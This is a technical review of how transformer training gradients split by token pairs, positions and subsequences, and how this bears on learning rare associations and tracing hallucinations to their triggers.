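$$\nabla_{W_{KQ}}\mathcal L=\sum_t\sum_{i\le t}\beta_{ti}\;x_i\,x_t^\top,\qquad \beta_{ti}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_{ti}}$$

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, state this result for every layer of a transformer. Their proof drops the softmax and follows each error only through the later layers at position $t$, although other positions may also use the vector at $t$. But neither simplification is necessary. If $\delta_t$ is the full error vector for the head's output at $t$, the coefficient with softmax is

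$$\beta_{ti}=A_{ti}\Big(b_{ti}-\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}\,b_{tj}\Big),\qquad b_{ti}=\delta_t^\top W_{OV}\,x_i$$

Here $b_{ti}$ is the rate at which the loss rises as position $t$ takes in more of what position $i$ passes on. The expression is the softmax gradient from the earlier derivation with its terms regrouped.

The head from the earlier example gives "coffee" a weight of 0.65 and the four other words about 0.09 each. Suppose $b$ is −1 for "coffee", because attending to it reduces the loss, and 0 for the others. The coefficient is then about −0.23 for the pair (coffee, at) and +0.06 for each of the other four pairs. A gradient step raises the score of "coffee" and lowers the other scores, even though attending to those words does not increase the loss. The coefficients for each current position always add up to zero, so a pair can get a large coefficient because of the other pairs.

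In the first layer, these terms are close to contributions of two-token subsequences with gaps. If the embeddings contain no information about position, every occurrence of (coffee, at) has the same outer product, and we can add up its coefficients over the whole training set. But as in the earlier derivation, there is no separate term for each next token. In later layers, each of the two vectors is a mixture of information from several tokens, so the pair identifies two positions rather than two tokens.

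(Many current models, including the Llama and Mistral families, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The merged matrix then varies with the distance between the two tokens, so the split by pairs applies to the separate query and key matrices instead.)

Saponati and colleagues studied the pattern that all these terms leave in the matrix. In a model like BERT, which predicts missing words from the words on both sides, either token in a pair can help predict the other. The outer products therefore occur in both orders with similar coefficients, which pushes the matrix towards symmetry. In a next-token predictor, only earlier tokens help predict later ones, so the first token of a six-token sentence is context for the other five but has no context itself. They argue that this produces "directionality", meaning a few unusually large columns, which correspond to dimensions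 of the attended token's vector.

Measurements on pretrained models agree with this. Models trained in both directions had more symmetric matrices than next-token predictors such as GPT, LLaMA3 and Mistral, which had more directional ones. The same difference emerged as 12-layer models were trained from scratch. Starting BERT-like models with symmetric matrices sped up training in most cases. On Wikipedia, a 4-layer model needed 73 percent fewer passes through the data to reach the ordinary model's final loss, and a 12-layer model needed 20 percent fewer. A 12-layer model trained on online comments showed no reduction.

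The theoretical argument for directionality is weaker than the measurements because it assumes token embeddings are independent random vectors with mean zero, while words in real text depend on one another. These patterns fit the formula, but they don't show which pairs of words produced them.

### By route

An error at one position can change how the model processes an earlier position, because attention connects the two. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) used the term "pre-caching" for when a model learns to compute features at one position that are irrelevant to the current prediction but useful for later ones. They contrasted this with "breadcrumbs", where the features that help the current prediction also happen to help later ones. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" models without letting gradients flow to earlier positions.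 They found clear pre-caching in a synthetic task. Their results for language fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, turned this idea into an exact three-way split. Choose a layer $k$ and a position $i$. Write $L_j$ for the loss of the prediction made at position $j$, and $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ for the same loss when backpropagation treats the vector at layer $k$ and position $i$ as a constant. (This "stop-gradient" changes no predictions, only which paths the gradient can take.) The three parts are

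$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct}&=\nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}\\
\text{pre-cached}&=\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\big)\\
\text{shared}&=\sum_j\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}
\end{aligned}$$

The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up to the full gradient because the stop-gradient terms cancel. In "She never drinks coffee at night", let $i$ be the position of "coffee". The direct part comes from predicting "at" there. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, such as "night", that use the vector at "coffee". The shared part does not pass through that vector, but it still affects how the model processes "coffee" because every position uses the same matrices.

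If the model uses a parameter only up to layer $k$, every path from that parameter to a loss crosses layer $k$ at exactly one position. For such parameters, the shared part for "coffee" is therefore the sum of the direct and pre-cached parts for all other positions. Repeating the calculation for every position splits the gradient completely by the position where a path crosses layer $k$ and the prediction where it ends. The terms refer to positions, not to tokens or subsequences.

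A model can learn to detect a pair of tokens at one position because of errors it makes much later in the text, as one of the paper's toy tasks shows. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten copies of the token that most often came after "A" in the first half. To solve the task, a two-layer model first has to mark the tokens that come directly after an "A". Marking them doesn't help predict the next random token, so the direct gradient doesn't train the model to do it, and myopic models could not solve the task.

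The paper's main experiment used the board game Othello. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random games, written as lists of moves, then fitted linear probes to predict the state of each square from the model's vectors. They retrained the model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. At every step, they measured how far each part of the update moved those vectors towards their final values along the probe's direction. They counted a square as useful if flipping its piece would change the legal next moves. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals over training.

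| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero. The other two parts are positive, and the shared part appears to be the larger of the two. This explains why the model represents these squares at all, and why it represents them less well than useful ones. The results come from one training run and cover 16 central squares at every fourth move.

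In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could read grammatical features such as parts of speech about equally well with or without it. Retraining Gemma 2, a larger pretrained model, was too expensive, so the team estimated the ratio of pre-cached to direct gradient by removing one feature at a time and comparing the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code or formal structure. Features with a high pre-cached share were less useful for predicting several tokens ahead, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

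Rofin and colleagues also made their split work for the optimiser Adam, which keeps a running average of the gradient and divides each entry by a measure of that entry's recent size. They kept a separate running average for each part and divided all of them by the same measure, computed from the full gradient, so the parts add up exactly to the change in the parameters. The same method would work for a split by subsequence, although each subsequence's share of the update would depend on all the others because they share a divisor.

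### By set of unmasked tokens

To split a real model's gradient by tokens without assuming anything about its features, we can compute what the gradient would be if some tokens were missing. Write $G(S)$ for the gradient when only the tokens in the set $S$ are visible and a neutral placeholder masks the rest, with the same next token as the target. Inclusion-exclusion assigns each set $T$ the part of the gradient that its smaller subsets don't explain:

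$$m(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,G(R)$$

For the two tokens "coffee" and "at", the terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
m(\text{coffee})&=G(\text{coffee})-G(\varnothing)\\
m(\text{at})&=G(\text{at})-G(\varnothing)\\
m(\text{coffee, at})&=G(\text{coffee, at})-G(\text{coffee})-G(\text{at})+G(\varnothing)
\end{aligned}$$

The terms for all nonempty sets of positions, plus $G(\varnothing)$, the gradient when everything is masked, add up to the gradient for the full context. This is true for any number of tokens and any network. Adding up the terms for all sets of positions that contain the same tokens in the same order, over the whole training set, then gives one term per subsequence.

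*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) applies the same formula to a network's output and calls the resulting terms Harsanyi dividends, a name from game theory. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) explains a network's output as a sum of these dividends, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) proves that the sum is correct for every masked version of an input. The algebra is the same for gradients, but a limited search found no published work that applies it to them, only to outputs and performance scores.

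Exact sums don't guarantee that the terms mean what one would expect. Suppose "night" and "home" are the only possible next tokens, and "night" is correct. "Coffee" and "at" each raise the logit of "night" by 1 through a weight of their own, and the model has no feature for the pair. The gradient for the weight that connects "coffee" to "night" is the prediction error for "night" when "coffee" is visible, and zero when it is masked:

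| Visible tokens | Probability of "night" | Gradient for the "coffee" weight |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.500 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.731 | −0.269 |
| at | 0.731 | 0 |
| both | 0.881 | −0.119 |

Inclusion-exclusion assigns −0.269 to "coffee", 0 to "at", and +0.150 to the pair. The pair's term is nonzero even though the model has no feature for the pair, because "at" already makes "night" more likely, which leaves less error to correct. The model-based derivation assigns −0.119 to "coffee" and 0 to the pair for this weight.

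We can avoid this by fixing the prediction errors at their values for the full context and applying inclusion-exclusion only to the derivatives of the logits. The resulting contributions still add up to the gradient for a single task, because that gradient is the sum of the logit derivatives, each multiplied by its prediction error. In the example, the derivative of the logit for "night" is 1 whenever "coffee" is visible, so "coffee" gets −0.119 and the pair gets zero. For the final linear map, this version reproduces the model-based contributions exactly if the features have constant weights and masked tokens add no features. If the weights vary because tokens compete for attention, this version assigns the variation to larger sets of tokens.

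The choice of placeholder also affects the result. Replacing "at" with "after" instead of something neutral might lower the logit of "night" by 1. The probability of "night" with "coffee" visible would then be 0.5. In the original version of the method, the term for "coffee" changes from −0.269 to −0.5, and the term for the pair from +0.150 to +0.381. Both sets of terms add up to −0.119. Deleting a token instead would shift the positions of later tokens, and a blank vector may be unlike any input the model was trained on, so the model's output could be arbitrary.

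The biggest obstacle is that a context of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ masked versions, each of which needs its own gradient. The five words of "She never drinks coffee at" need 32 gradients, and 20 tokens need over a million. For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing just the 32 gradients at two bytes per number would take 448 gigabytes.

Using only the terms for single tokens and pairs takes much less computation. It requires 211 masked gradients for 20 tokens, or about 2.1 million for a context of 2,048. The total then differs from the true gradient by the sum of the terms for larger sets, which could be large. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) applies inclusion-exclusion to the performance gains of AI search agents and measures all 16 combinations of four roles. With one base model, the reasoning role gained only 0.1 points by itself, but its interaction with one other role added 8.8. Measuring the roles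 one at a time would have missed that interaction. Similarly, stopping at pairs can miss effects that need three or more tokens.

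## Are frequent subsequences learned first?

Sun and colleagues predict that the stronger learning signals of frequent subsequences will lead a model to repeat common but wrong associations and neglect rare but correct ones. This prediction combines three claims: that frequent subsequences contribute more to the gradient, that the model learns them earlier, and that the finished model is more accurate on them. The ten-task example showed that the first claim holds reliably only when the probability gaps are similar. The other two claims are about how training proceeds and how it ends, so they can't be tested with a single gradient. Sun and colleagues' comparison with training data uses a finished model, so it doesn't show the order of learning either.

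### Learning speed under gradient descent

For some models, we can calculate the speed of learning exactly. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. It has one parameter $W_{ij}$ for each current token $i$ and next token $j$, and training minimises the squared difference between these predictions and the actual outcomes. The derivative with respect to one parameter is

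$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\pi_i\,\big(W_{ij}-\pi_{j\mid i}\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $\pi_{j\mid i}$ is how often $j$ comes next after it. This is frequency times gap, for subsequences that consist of the current token only. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the gap by $1-\eta\pi_i$, so the gap closes faster for frequent tokens. The frequency of the next token doesn't affect the speed.

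The differences can be very large. Words in real text roughly follow Zipf's law, so the *k*-th most common word is about 1/*k* as frequent as the most common one. If the step size is $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the most common token, that token's gaps close in one step. The gaps for the 1,000th most common token take 693 steps to halve, and those for the 10,000th take about 6,900. Much larger steps would not work, because above $2/\pi_1$ the gaps for the most common token would grow with every step.

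*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for the cross-entropy loss. In its simplest setting, each next token always follows the same context, and the context vectors are orthogonal. With very small gradient steps, the loss for a next token of frequency $\pi$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi t)$, where $t$ is the training time. A token that is a hundred times rarer therefore takes a hundred times longer to reach the same loss.

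Contexts and next tokens are equally frequent in that setting, so it can't show which frequency matters. They separate the two in another example, where gradient descent can fit rare next tokens as fast as common ones if all the training contexts have nearly orthogonal vectors. The decomposition explains why. If each of *n* contexts has its own direction, then each is a feature with frequency 1/*n*, however common its next token is. The rarity of the input feature, not the next token, slows learning here, as Sun and colleagues assume.

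### Gradient descent and Adam on rare tokens

The strongest objection to inferring earlier learning from a larger gradient is that developers usually train language models with Adam or a related optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. These optimisers rescale the gradient, so a parameter with a consistently small gradient can still change quickly.

Kunstner and colleagues tested the difference by training a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. They sorted the next tokens by frequency and divided them into ten groups, each with about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent, which takes plain gradient steps, each computed from a batch of text, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced the loss in every group. The pattern was similar for the validation loss, which is measured on text outside the training set.

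They reproduced the effect with images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so each set of classes made up half of the data. They made the new classes by copying existing images and adding a barcode in one corner. Gradient descent fitted the original classes but made almost no progress on the new ones, while Adam made progress on both.

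Sun and colleagues attribute the neglect of rare patterns to "weak or inconsistent updates", but it can happen without inconsistent updates. In several of their experiments, Kunstner and colleagues computed every gradient from the full training set, so every step included all the rare classes, and gradient descent was still slow to learn them. Gradient descent did better when rare classes were given more weight in the loss, which suggests that their small gradients were the problem.

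Rescaling can remove the effect of frequency. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and changes every parameter by the same amount $\eta$. In the model that predicts from the current token, each gap then shrinks by $\eta$ per step. If $j$ follows $i$ half the time and training starts from zero, the model needs $0.5/\eta$ steps to learn this, however rare $i$ is. Sign descent behaved much like Adam when Kunstner and colleagues used both to train the last layer of a small transformer.

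A drawback of sign descent is that each parameter eventually jumps back and forth around its target. A larger vocabulary has more parameters doing this, so it requires smaller steps. Kunstner and Bach calculated how many steps each method needs for a vocabulary of *d* tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value grows as $d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$ for gradient descent and as $\sqrt d$ for sign descent. For a target of 10 percent, a vocabulary four times as large takes about 3.5 times as many steps with gradient descent and twice as many with sign descent. For a target of 50 percent, the number of steps grows at the same rate for both methods.

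They estimate that sign descent is about a hundred times faster than gradient descent for common vocabulary sizes. The formulas also matched their measurements on real web text with 32,000 tokens. But if token frequencies fell off much more steeply than under Zipf's law, sign descent would scale worse than gradient descent.

### How Adam can still favour frequent pairs

Adam rescales individual entries of a matrix, and an entry can combine contributions from several subsequences. For example, a frequent pair of a subsequence and its correct next token might have a coefficient of −0.30, and a rare pair −0.03. If the embeddings of the two subsequences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so are those of the two next tokens, each pair has its own entry in the gradient matrix. Sign descent then changes both entries by the same amount.

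Now rotate both sets of embeddings by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They are still orthogonal, but the gradient becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.165&-0.135\\-0.135&-0.165\end{pmatrix}$$

All four entries have the same sign because the frequent pair dominates each of them. Sign descent therefore raises all four by the same amount, which helps only the frequent pair. The table shows how much one step of size 1 raises each pair's correct logit.

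| Method | Frequent pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, either embeddings | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Sign descent, original embeddings | 1 | 1 |
| Sign descent, rotated embeddings | 2 | 0 |
| Idealised Muon, either embeddings | 1 | 1 |

With rotated embeddings, sign descent favours the frequent pair even more than gradient descent does. The rare pair makes no progress until the frequent pair's coefficient is smaller than its own. Muon avoids this because it rescales the gradient matrix as a whole, splitting it into orthogonal outer products and giving them all roughly the same size. In this example, that equalises the two pairs.

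*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) proves a more general result for a one-layer associative memory. Muon learns common and rare classes evenly for any embeddings, while Adam can learn them very unevenly for some embeddings. In experiments with language models, most of Muon's advantage came from using it on the feed-forward layers and on the value and output matrices of the attention layers. The subsequence decomposition also works best on the output-value matrix.

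This suggests that Adam's effect varies within a transformer. In the input and output embedding tables, each token has its own parameters, so Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling can compensate for a token's rarity. Kunstner and Bach cite two 2025 studies that found Adam's handling of the first and last layers to be one of its main benefits. In the matrices between these layers, subsequences share entries, so frequent subsequences may keep an advantage.

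### Stages of factual recall

Two tokens in the same prompt can also differ in frequency. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studied a task in which every prompt contains a subject, a relation and some irrelevant tokens in random positions. The model has to predict the answer that matches both the subject and the relation. For example, the subject "France" and the relation "capital" should give "Paris".

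Nichani and colleagues proved that training can pass through a "hallucination stage", in which the model ignores the subject. If there are many more subjects than relations, the weights for relations grow first, while those for subjects stay close to zero. Asked for the capital of France, the model gives each country's capital a probability that reflects how common it is among the answers to "capital" questions. The stage arises because each relation occurs with many subjects. It doesn't depend on some facts being rarer than others, since all the facts in the theorem are equally frequent.

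One of their experiments had 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation. If all these answers are equally common, and the untrained model gives each of the 32 answers the same probability, the coefficients for a correct answer are:

| Token | Frequency | Predicted probability | Actual share | Gap | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.125 | −0.094 | −0.023 |
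| Subject | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.25 | −0.219 | −0.014 |

The subject has the larger gap because it narrows the answer to four possibilities, while the relation narrows it only to eight. But the relation is four times as frequent and has the larger coefficient.

A difference this small can still produce separate stages because the model multiplies two trained quantities, the attention to a token and the token's effect on the answer. When one grows, the other's gradient grows too. While predictions are still nearly uniform, both grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the square root of the sum of the token's squared coefficients over all answers. The rate is about 0.077 for a relation and 0.029 for a subject. By the time a relation's attention weight has grown a thousandfold from a very small starting value, a subject's has grown only about ninefold.

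The measured loss followed this sequence. It started at the level of a uniform guess, levelled off at log 8, the lowest loss possible using the relation alone, and then fell to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this many relations and answers, so the stage can occur well outside the range the theorem covers. Nichani and colleagues found a similar stage with softmax attention and random embeddings.

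However, the proof is for gradient descent with very small steps, linear attention and orthogonal embeddings. Sign descent could skip the stage. Suppose each token has its own parameters, all tokens start with the same attention, and the irrelevant tokens have coefficients of exactly zero. One sign-descent step on the output weights then favours the relation's eight answers and the subject's four answers by equal amounts. Only the correct answer is in both groups, so it immediately gets the highest probability. With rotated embeddings or noisy coefficients, this could fail.

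### Patterns that need new features

A model might learn one pattern before another for reasons other than frequency. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that classifies texts by whether they contain both of two target words, such as "Bob" and "banana". Half of the texts contain both, a sixth contain only the first, a sixth only the second, and a sixth neither. All of the texts also have one other word in common.

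In the first phase of training, the attention matrices barely change. The model learns a positive score for each target word and a negative one for the common word. These scores are enough to classify every training text correctly. With scores of 2, 2 and −3, for example, the total is +1 for texts with both target words, −1 for those with one and −3 for those with neither. In the second phase, the two target words start to attend more strongly to each other, and the loss falls close to zero.

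The coefficients before training don't predict this order. If the model starts by giving both classes a probability of 0.5, the coefficients for the class "both words present" are:

| Feature | Frequency | Gap | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One target word | 0.67 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Both target words, in any order | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The common word is the most frequent feature, but it has no initial coefficient. Its gap becomes positive only after the target words have pushed the average prediction above 0.5. The combination of both words would have the largest coefficient, but the model starts without a feature for it and so learns the single words first.

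*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows how missing features can lead to plateaus, long periods in which the loss hardly changes. In the paper's task, each training sequence follows its own randomly drawn rules. For example, the token 3 might usually follow (1, 4) in one sequence and rarely do so in the next. The model can't store these rules in its parameters, so it has to infer them by counting what happened earlier in the same sequence. The n-gram statistics in this work therefore come from the context and not from the training corpus.

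A simple way to predict the next token is to find earlier occurrences of the current token and count which tokens followed. Matching the last two tokens works better. Varre and colleagues proved for a simplified two-layer transformer that the parameters for such shorter matches are near-stationary points. The gradient there approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the parameters get larger, even when a longer match would reduce the loss.

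The reason is similar to why (singer, El) has zero gap. When the model matches only one token, its predictions are correct on average over all contexts that share the current token, so the errors cancel. In the ten-task example, (Latin, El) got a coefficient as soon as it was available as a feature, but here the feature for the older token does not exist yet. The attention head that would retrieve that token is switched off, and the second layer would not use its output even if it were on. Neither the head nor the second layer gets a useful gradient while the other is inactive.

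In one experiment, Varre and colleagues used sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five, in which each token depended on the previous two. The first layer had two attention heads, which at first spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. During a later plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token. Then one switched to the token before that, and the loss fell again. Looking two tokens back would have improved the predictions in every training sequence, yet the model learned to do it last. They trained the model with Adam, which rescales the gradient, so rescaling does not by itself remove plateaus.

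The theorem doesn't determine how long a plateau lasts or which match the model learns first. Under some further assumptions, a match with only the token two places back can also be near-stationary. The order of learning is even harder to interpret in natural text. Varre and colleagues cite Nguyen's n-gram study as evidence that language models learn simple n-gram patterns before more complex ones. But a short subsequence is at least as frequent as any longer one that contains it, so this order could come from frequency, from the time needed to build features, or from both. One could separate these causes by comparing subsequences that have the same length and similar gaps but different frequencies.

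### Do rare associations stay unlearned?

A model can still reach high final accuracy on associations it learns late. In the simple cross-entropy model of Kunstner and colleagues, the loss eventually approaches zero for every next token, including the rarest. Nichani and colleagues also prove that their factual-recall model leaves the hallucination stage and reaches a loss of nearly zero. In these models, a rare association stays unlearned only if training stops too early.

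Limited capacity can have a more lasting effect. Nichani and colleagues consider a set of random associations, each of which has one of *M* equally likely answers. Storing one answer takes $\log_2 M$ bits, so a model of *B* bits has room for about $B/\log_2 M$ associations. They prove that the average loss is at least

$$\log M\times(\text{share of prompts about all other associations})$$

when the model has room for only the most frequent ones. For example, a model of 10,000 bits can store about 1,000 associations with 1,024 possible answers each. If the remaining associations make up 5 percent of prompts, the average loss is at least 0.35.

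Such a model minimises its average loss by storing the frequent associations and leaving out the rare ones. This follows from the loss and the size of the model, so it is true for any optimiser and doesn't require rare subsequences to have small gradients. However, the argument depends on the associations being random. If some rare ones follow from a general rule, the model can learn them without storing each separately.

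It is unclear how much of this applies to a particular language model. In the small transformers of Nichani and colleagues, the number of facts a model could recall with at least 99 percent accuracy grew in proportion to its parameter count. But text also contains many regularities that don't need to be stored one by one, so a ratio such as Olmo-7B's 400 training tokens per parameter is a poor measure of how many associations a model has to leave out.

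Some measurements can't distinguish a rare association that the model has learned from one that it hasn't. One of these is the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the set of parameter values with nearly the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. To study which patterns affect it, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) arranges the probabilities of continuations given contexts in a matrix and splits that matrix into patterns called modes. One mode in a large text collection links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next token "to".

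Frequent patterns tend to have larger modes. In the simplest case, where one token always follows another and never occurs elsewhere, the size of the mode is the square root of the pair's frequency. A pair with a frequency of one in 10,000 therefore has a mode of size 0.01, and one with a frequency of one in a million has a mode of size 0.001. Chen and Murfet show that removing the smallest modes from the data hardly changes estimates of the coefficient, provided those modes have little effect on the model's gradient.

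They justify that condition partly by supposing that models learn coarse distinctions before finer ones, so the result isn't independent evidence that models learn frequent patterns first. Where the condition holds, the coefficient is a poor way to check whether a model has learned a rare association. Testing the model on prompts that require the association is more direct. If the model fails, training it for longer and training a larger one could help show whether training time or capacity was the obstacle.

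## How are wrong answers traced to subsequences in the training corpus?

Sun and colleagues trace a model's wrong answers to its training corpus in two steps. They first search the prompt for the subsequence that most reliably reproduces the wrong answer, then count how often that answer follows the subsequence in the corpus. The search is a form of input attribution, and neither step uses the training gradient.

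### The association score

The association score measures how much more likely an output becomes when the input contains a given subsequence. Write $q$ for the subsequence in the input and $o$ for the output, which can itself be a subsequence of a longer answer:

$$\Psi(o,q)=\log\frac{P(\text{answer contains }o\mid\text{input contains }q)}{P(\text{answer contains }o)}$$

The probabilities are taken over real-world inputs and answers sampled from the model. Suppose a model mentions Elton John in 1 percent of all its answers, and in 10 percent of its answers to inputs that contain (Lion, King). The score is then log 10, or about 2.3. A score of zero means the subsequence makes no difference, and a negative score means it makes the output less likely. The formula extends pointwise mutual information, which linguists use to measure how strongly two words are associated.

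Sun and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a successful singer born in New York. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Olmo-7B more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. The added sentence denies a connection with the film but still contains the subsequence "Lion King".

Unlike a contribution to the gradient, the association score can remain high after the model has learned a pattern.

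### Adding up the scores

Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the probability of an output after a particular input $s$:

$$\log P(o\mid s)=\log P(o)+\sum_{q\text{ in }s}\Psi(o,q)$$

The sum includes every subsequence of $s$. Its derivation uses Bayes' rule and treats the input as a collection of subsequences. It assumes that these subsequences occur independently of one another, both across all inputs and across the inputs that lead to $o$.

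The first assumption fails when one subsequence is part of another. An input that contains (a, b) also contains (a), so the probability of finding both is $P(a,b)$. Independence would require it to equal $P(a)\,P(a,b)$, which is true only if every input contains (a) or no input contains (a, b).

The error can be large. Suppose "Lion" and "King" only occur together in inputs, and the input is just "Lion King". Its three subsequences are (Lion), (King) and (Lion, King), each with a score of log 10. The formula multiplies the base rate of 1 percent by 10 three times, which gives a probability of 1,000 percent instead of 10 percent.

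The full input also counts as one of its own subsequences. If all inputs have the same length, no other input contains it, and its score equals $\log P(o\mid s)-\log P(o)$. The formula is then correct only if the other scores add up to zero.

Applying inclusion-exclusion to the scores would fix the double counting. In the example, (Lion) and (King) would each still score log 10, and the pair would score log 10 − 2 log 10 = −log 10. The total would correctly be log 10, but the pair's score would be negative even though the pair makes Elton John more likely.

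Sun and colleagues offer the formula as intuition rather than as a rigorous account. In their description, a model hallucinates when the wrong answer's scores have a larger sum than the right answer's. They then keep only the strongest subsequence for each answer. If the wrong answer's score is much higher, the model makes a confident mistake, as with the singer whose name begins with "El". If the two scores are similar, the answer depends on chance, as with questions about very rare facts, where both scores may be close to zero.

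Comparing scores in this way also requires the two answers to be about equally common overall, which is doubtful for Elton John and Elvis Crespo. Suppose a model names Elton John in 1 percent of its answers and Elvis Crespo in 0.01 percent. If a prompt makes Elton John twice as likely and Elvis Crespo 50 times as likely, their probabilities become 2 percent and 0.5 percent. Elvis Crespo, the right answer, has a much higher association score but remains less likely than Elton John because the model names him so much less often overall.

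### The tracing algorithm

The search for a trigger doesn't depend on the additive formula. For a given wrong answer, $P(o)$ is the same for every subsequence, so ranking subsequences by association score gives the same order as ranking them by how often the answer appears when each one is present.

Nobody can sample from all real-world inputs, so Sun and colleagues create 512 variants of the prompt. They replace randomly chosen tokens with tokens whose embeddings are most similar. In Olmo-7B, the nearest tokens to "born" include "died", "founded" and "married", and the nearest to "6" are other digits. They don't use BERT to choose the replacements because it is too predictable. For example, it tends to complete "ap" with "ple".

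The model then answers all the variants. To score (Lion, El) for the output (ton, John), the algorithm calculates how often the model answers "ton John" when the variant still contains "Lion" followed by "El". Since the replacements are random, the score reflects the effect of keeping these tokens, at least among variants of this kind.

A prompt of 30 tokens has about 155 million selections of 15 tokens, too many to check. The algorithm therefore uses beam search:

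1. Score every single token and keep the best 20.
2. Extend each of these by every token it doesn't yet include, keeping the original order.
3. Score the results, keep the best 20, and repeat until the subsequence is long enough.

For 30 tokens, this involves scoring at most about 6,300 candidates, and the same 512 answers can serve for all of them.

Beam search can miss tokens that matter only in combination. In the earlier task with "always sleeps so" and "never sleeps so", neither "always" nor "sleeps" alone makes "rested" more likely, but together they determine the answer. If a prompt has at most 20 tokens, a beam of 20 keeps all of them after the first step, so the search can discard useful candidates only once they contain two or more tokens.

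Long subsequences are also hard to score. If each token has a 50 percent chance of being replaced, a given set of four tokens remains intact in about 32 of the 512 variants, and a given set of nine in only about one. Replacing just 10 percent of the tokens would leave a given set of 15 intact in about 105 variants, but most of the remaining prompt would also be intact, making it harder to tell what the 15 tokens do by themselves.

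### The link that leads to "Adam"

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which they asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper from its link on arXiv, an online repository of research papers. The model described a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which introduced the Adam optimiser.

The search returned ten fragments, nearly all from the link, including "https", "xiv", "/pdf", "141" and "0". Together, the last two form the start of the paper's number, which stands for October 2014. The team then wrote new prompts around these fragments. One surrounded the link with random characters in several languages, and another with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. The final digits of the paper's number changed from prompt to prompt, but GPT-4o named the Adam paper in all four published examples.

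This shows that neither the request for a summary nor the exact number was necessary. It is weaker evidence for a small hidden trigger, since every prompt still contained most of the link. A model that can't open a link has to guess, and a famous machine-learning paper from 2014 is an obvious guess. Sun and colleagues note that other well-known papers may also come up. OpenAI has not published the training data, so the example can't be checked against it.

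### Reproducing the errors

For a larger test, Sun and colleagues used HALoGEN, a benchmark of 10,923 prompts that tend to produce hallucinations. They chose seven domains in which a program can check the answers, and selected from each the 100 prompts whose errors recurred most often when the model answered the same prompt repeatedly. The results therefore apply to recurring errors, and would probably be lower for occasional ones.

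Each method had to select half of the prompt's tokens. The team inserted blanks among these tokens to restore the prompt's original length, then filled the blanks in four ways: with BERT, with random tokens, with GPT-4o-mini, and by asking ChatGPT to write a new sentence around the selected tokens. Each way produced 25 prompts per subsequence. The reproducibility rate is the percentage of answers that contain the original wrong output, averaged over the four ways.

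The comparison included four established attribution methods. One uses attention weights, gradient SHAP uses gradients with respect to the input, and LIME and ReAgent alter the prompt. The table compares the search with the best of these methods in each domain. The bottom row gives the average for the best single method.

| Domain | Llama-70B, best baseline | Llama-70B, search | Olmo-7B, best baseline | Olmo-7B, search |
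|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages | 34.0 | 47.5 | 33.5 | 39.7 |
| Biographies | 4.9 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| False presuppositions | 6.1 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 57.6 |
| Prime numbers | 39.3 | 70.4 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| US senators | 11.1 | 42.9 | 13.7 | 30.1 |
| Counting questions | 58.4 | 86.8 | 64.1 | 75.5 |
| Scientific references | 14.7 | 30.1 | 27.4 | 48.4 |
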